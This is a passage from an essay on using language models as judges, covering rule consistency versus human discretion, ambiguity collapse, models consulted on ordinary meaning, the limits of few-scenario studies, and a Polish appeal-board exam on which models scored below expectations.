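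Defenders of human judges reply that rules can't anticipate every case. Posner and Saran write, as Norton quotes them, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength," because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. This is a better argument for the official who pays an applicant whose wages were late than for the judges in the war crimes appeal. The official can state the reason for the exception, and others can check whether it applies to them, but nobody can check a sympathy that a judge leaves out of the written decision.

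Some legal questions also have no single right answer. *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (Solum, 2026) presents work by Eric Alston and William Lehr describing three kinds of case that existing law does not settle. Two resemble Marmor's examples of vague words and of values with no common scale. In the third, new technology or social change has produced facts that nobody considered when making the law.

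In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) are concerned about models that give one answer when a term has several legitimate meanings. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalog instead of reviewing each book. Courts also settle the meaning of unclear words, but an identifiable judge has to justify the choice and a higher court can reverse it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful, but suggest designing systems that also show users the alternatives.

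Some judges have consulted models about the ordinary meaning of words. One federal appellate judge asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer didn't determine the outcome. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object that consulting models this way replaces a judge's decision about what the law is with a prediction of what many people would say.

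Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions vary much less than people's, which is usually an advantage. But suppose 60 out of 100 judges would grant a certain claim and 40 would refuse it. A model that always grants it treats every claimant alike, but higher courts no longer see the disagreement that would have shown them the law was unclear. If the 40 judges were right, the model decides every case wrongly. In a 2026 lecture, Posner said of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That preference is understandable, but a claimant who loses before a human judge might prefer the model, which would have granted the claim.

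The case for formalism is stronger where the law sets a clear rule, as in Wyoming. A standard like South Dakota's requires the judge to weigh the circumstances, so a model follows the law only if its answer changes when enough of those circumstances change. Where lawyers disagree about the answer, accuracy can't measure whether a model does this. Katz proposes also evaluating consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness.

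### How far a few scenarios generalize

The comparisons with federal judges use only two cases, a war crimes appeal and a car accident. Asking a model about the same accident a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how it treats that accident, but little evidence of how it would treat a custody dispute. Katz and Zamir's 50,000 decisions have the same limitation because they come from only six experiments. The original studies may also have been in the models' training data. Both were public before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the war crimes study was public long before GPT-4o.

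GPT-5's consistency may also depend on how clear the question was. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that earlier models often gave contradictory answers on appeals that had divided judges. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing only the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text could greatly change models' conclusions. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgments.

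Posner and Saran told the model which question to decide in both experiments, but real judges often have to work out what the questions are. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested this on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. The models did worse on the written part. GPT-4.1's judgment was well written, but the examiners found that it had invented a problem that wasn't in the case and filled its reasoning with unrelated decisions. Current models would probably do better, but we can't tell how much better from a perfect score on the choice between Kansas and Nebraska law.
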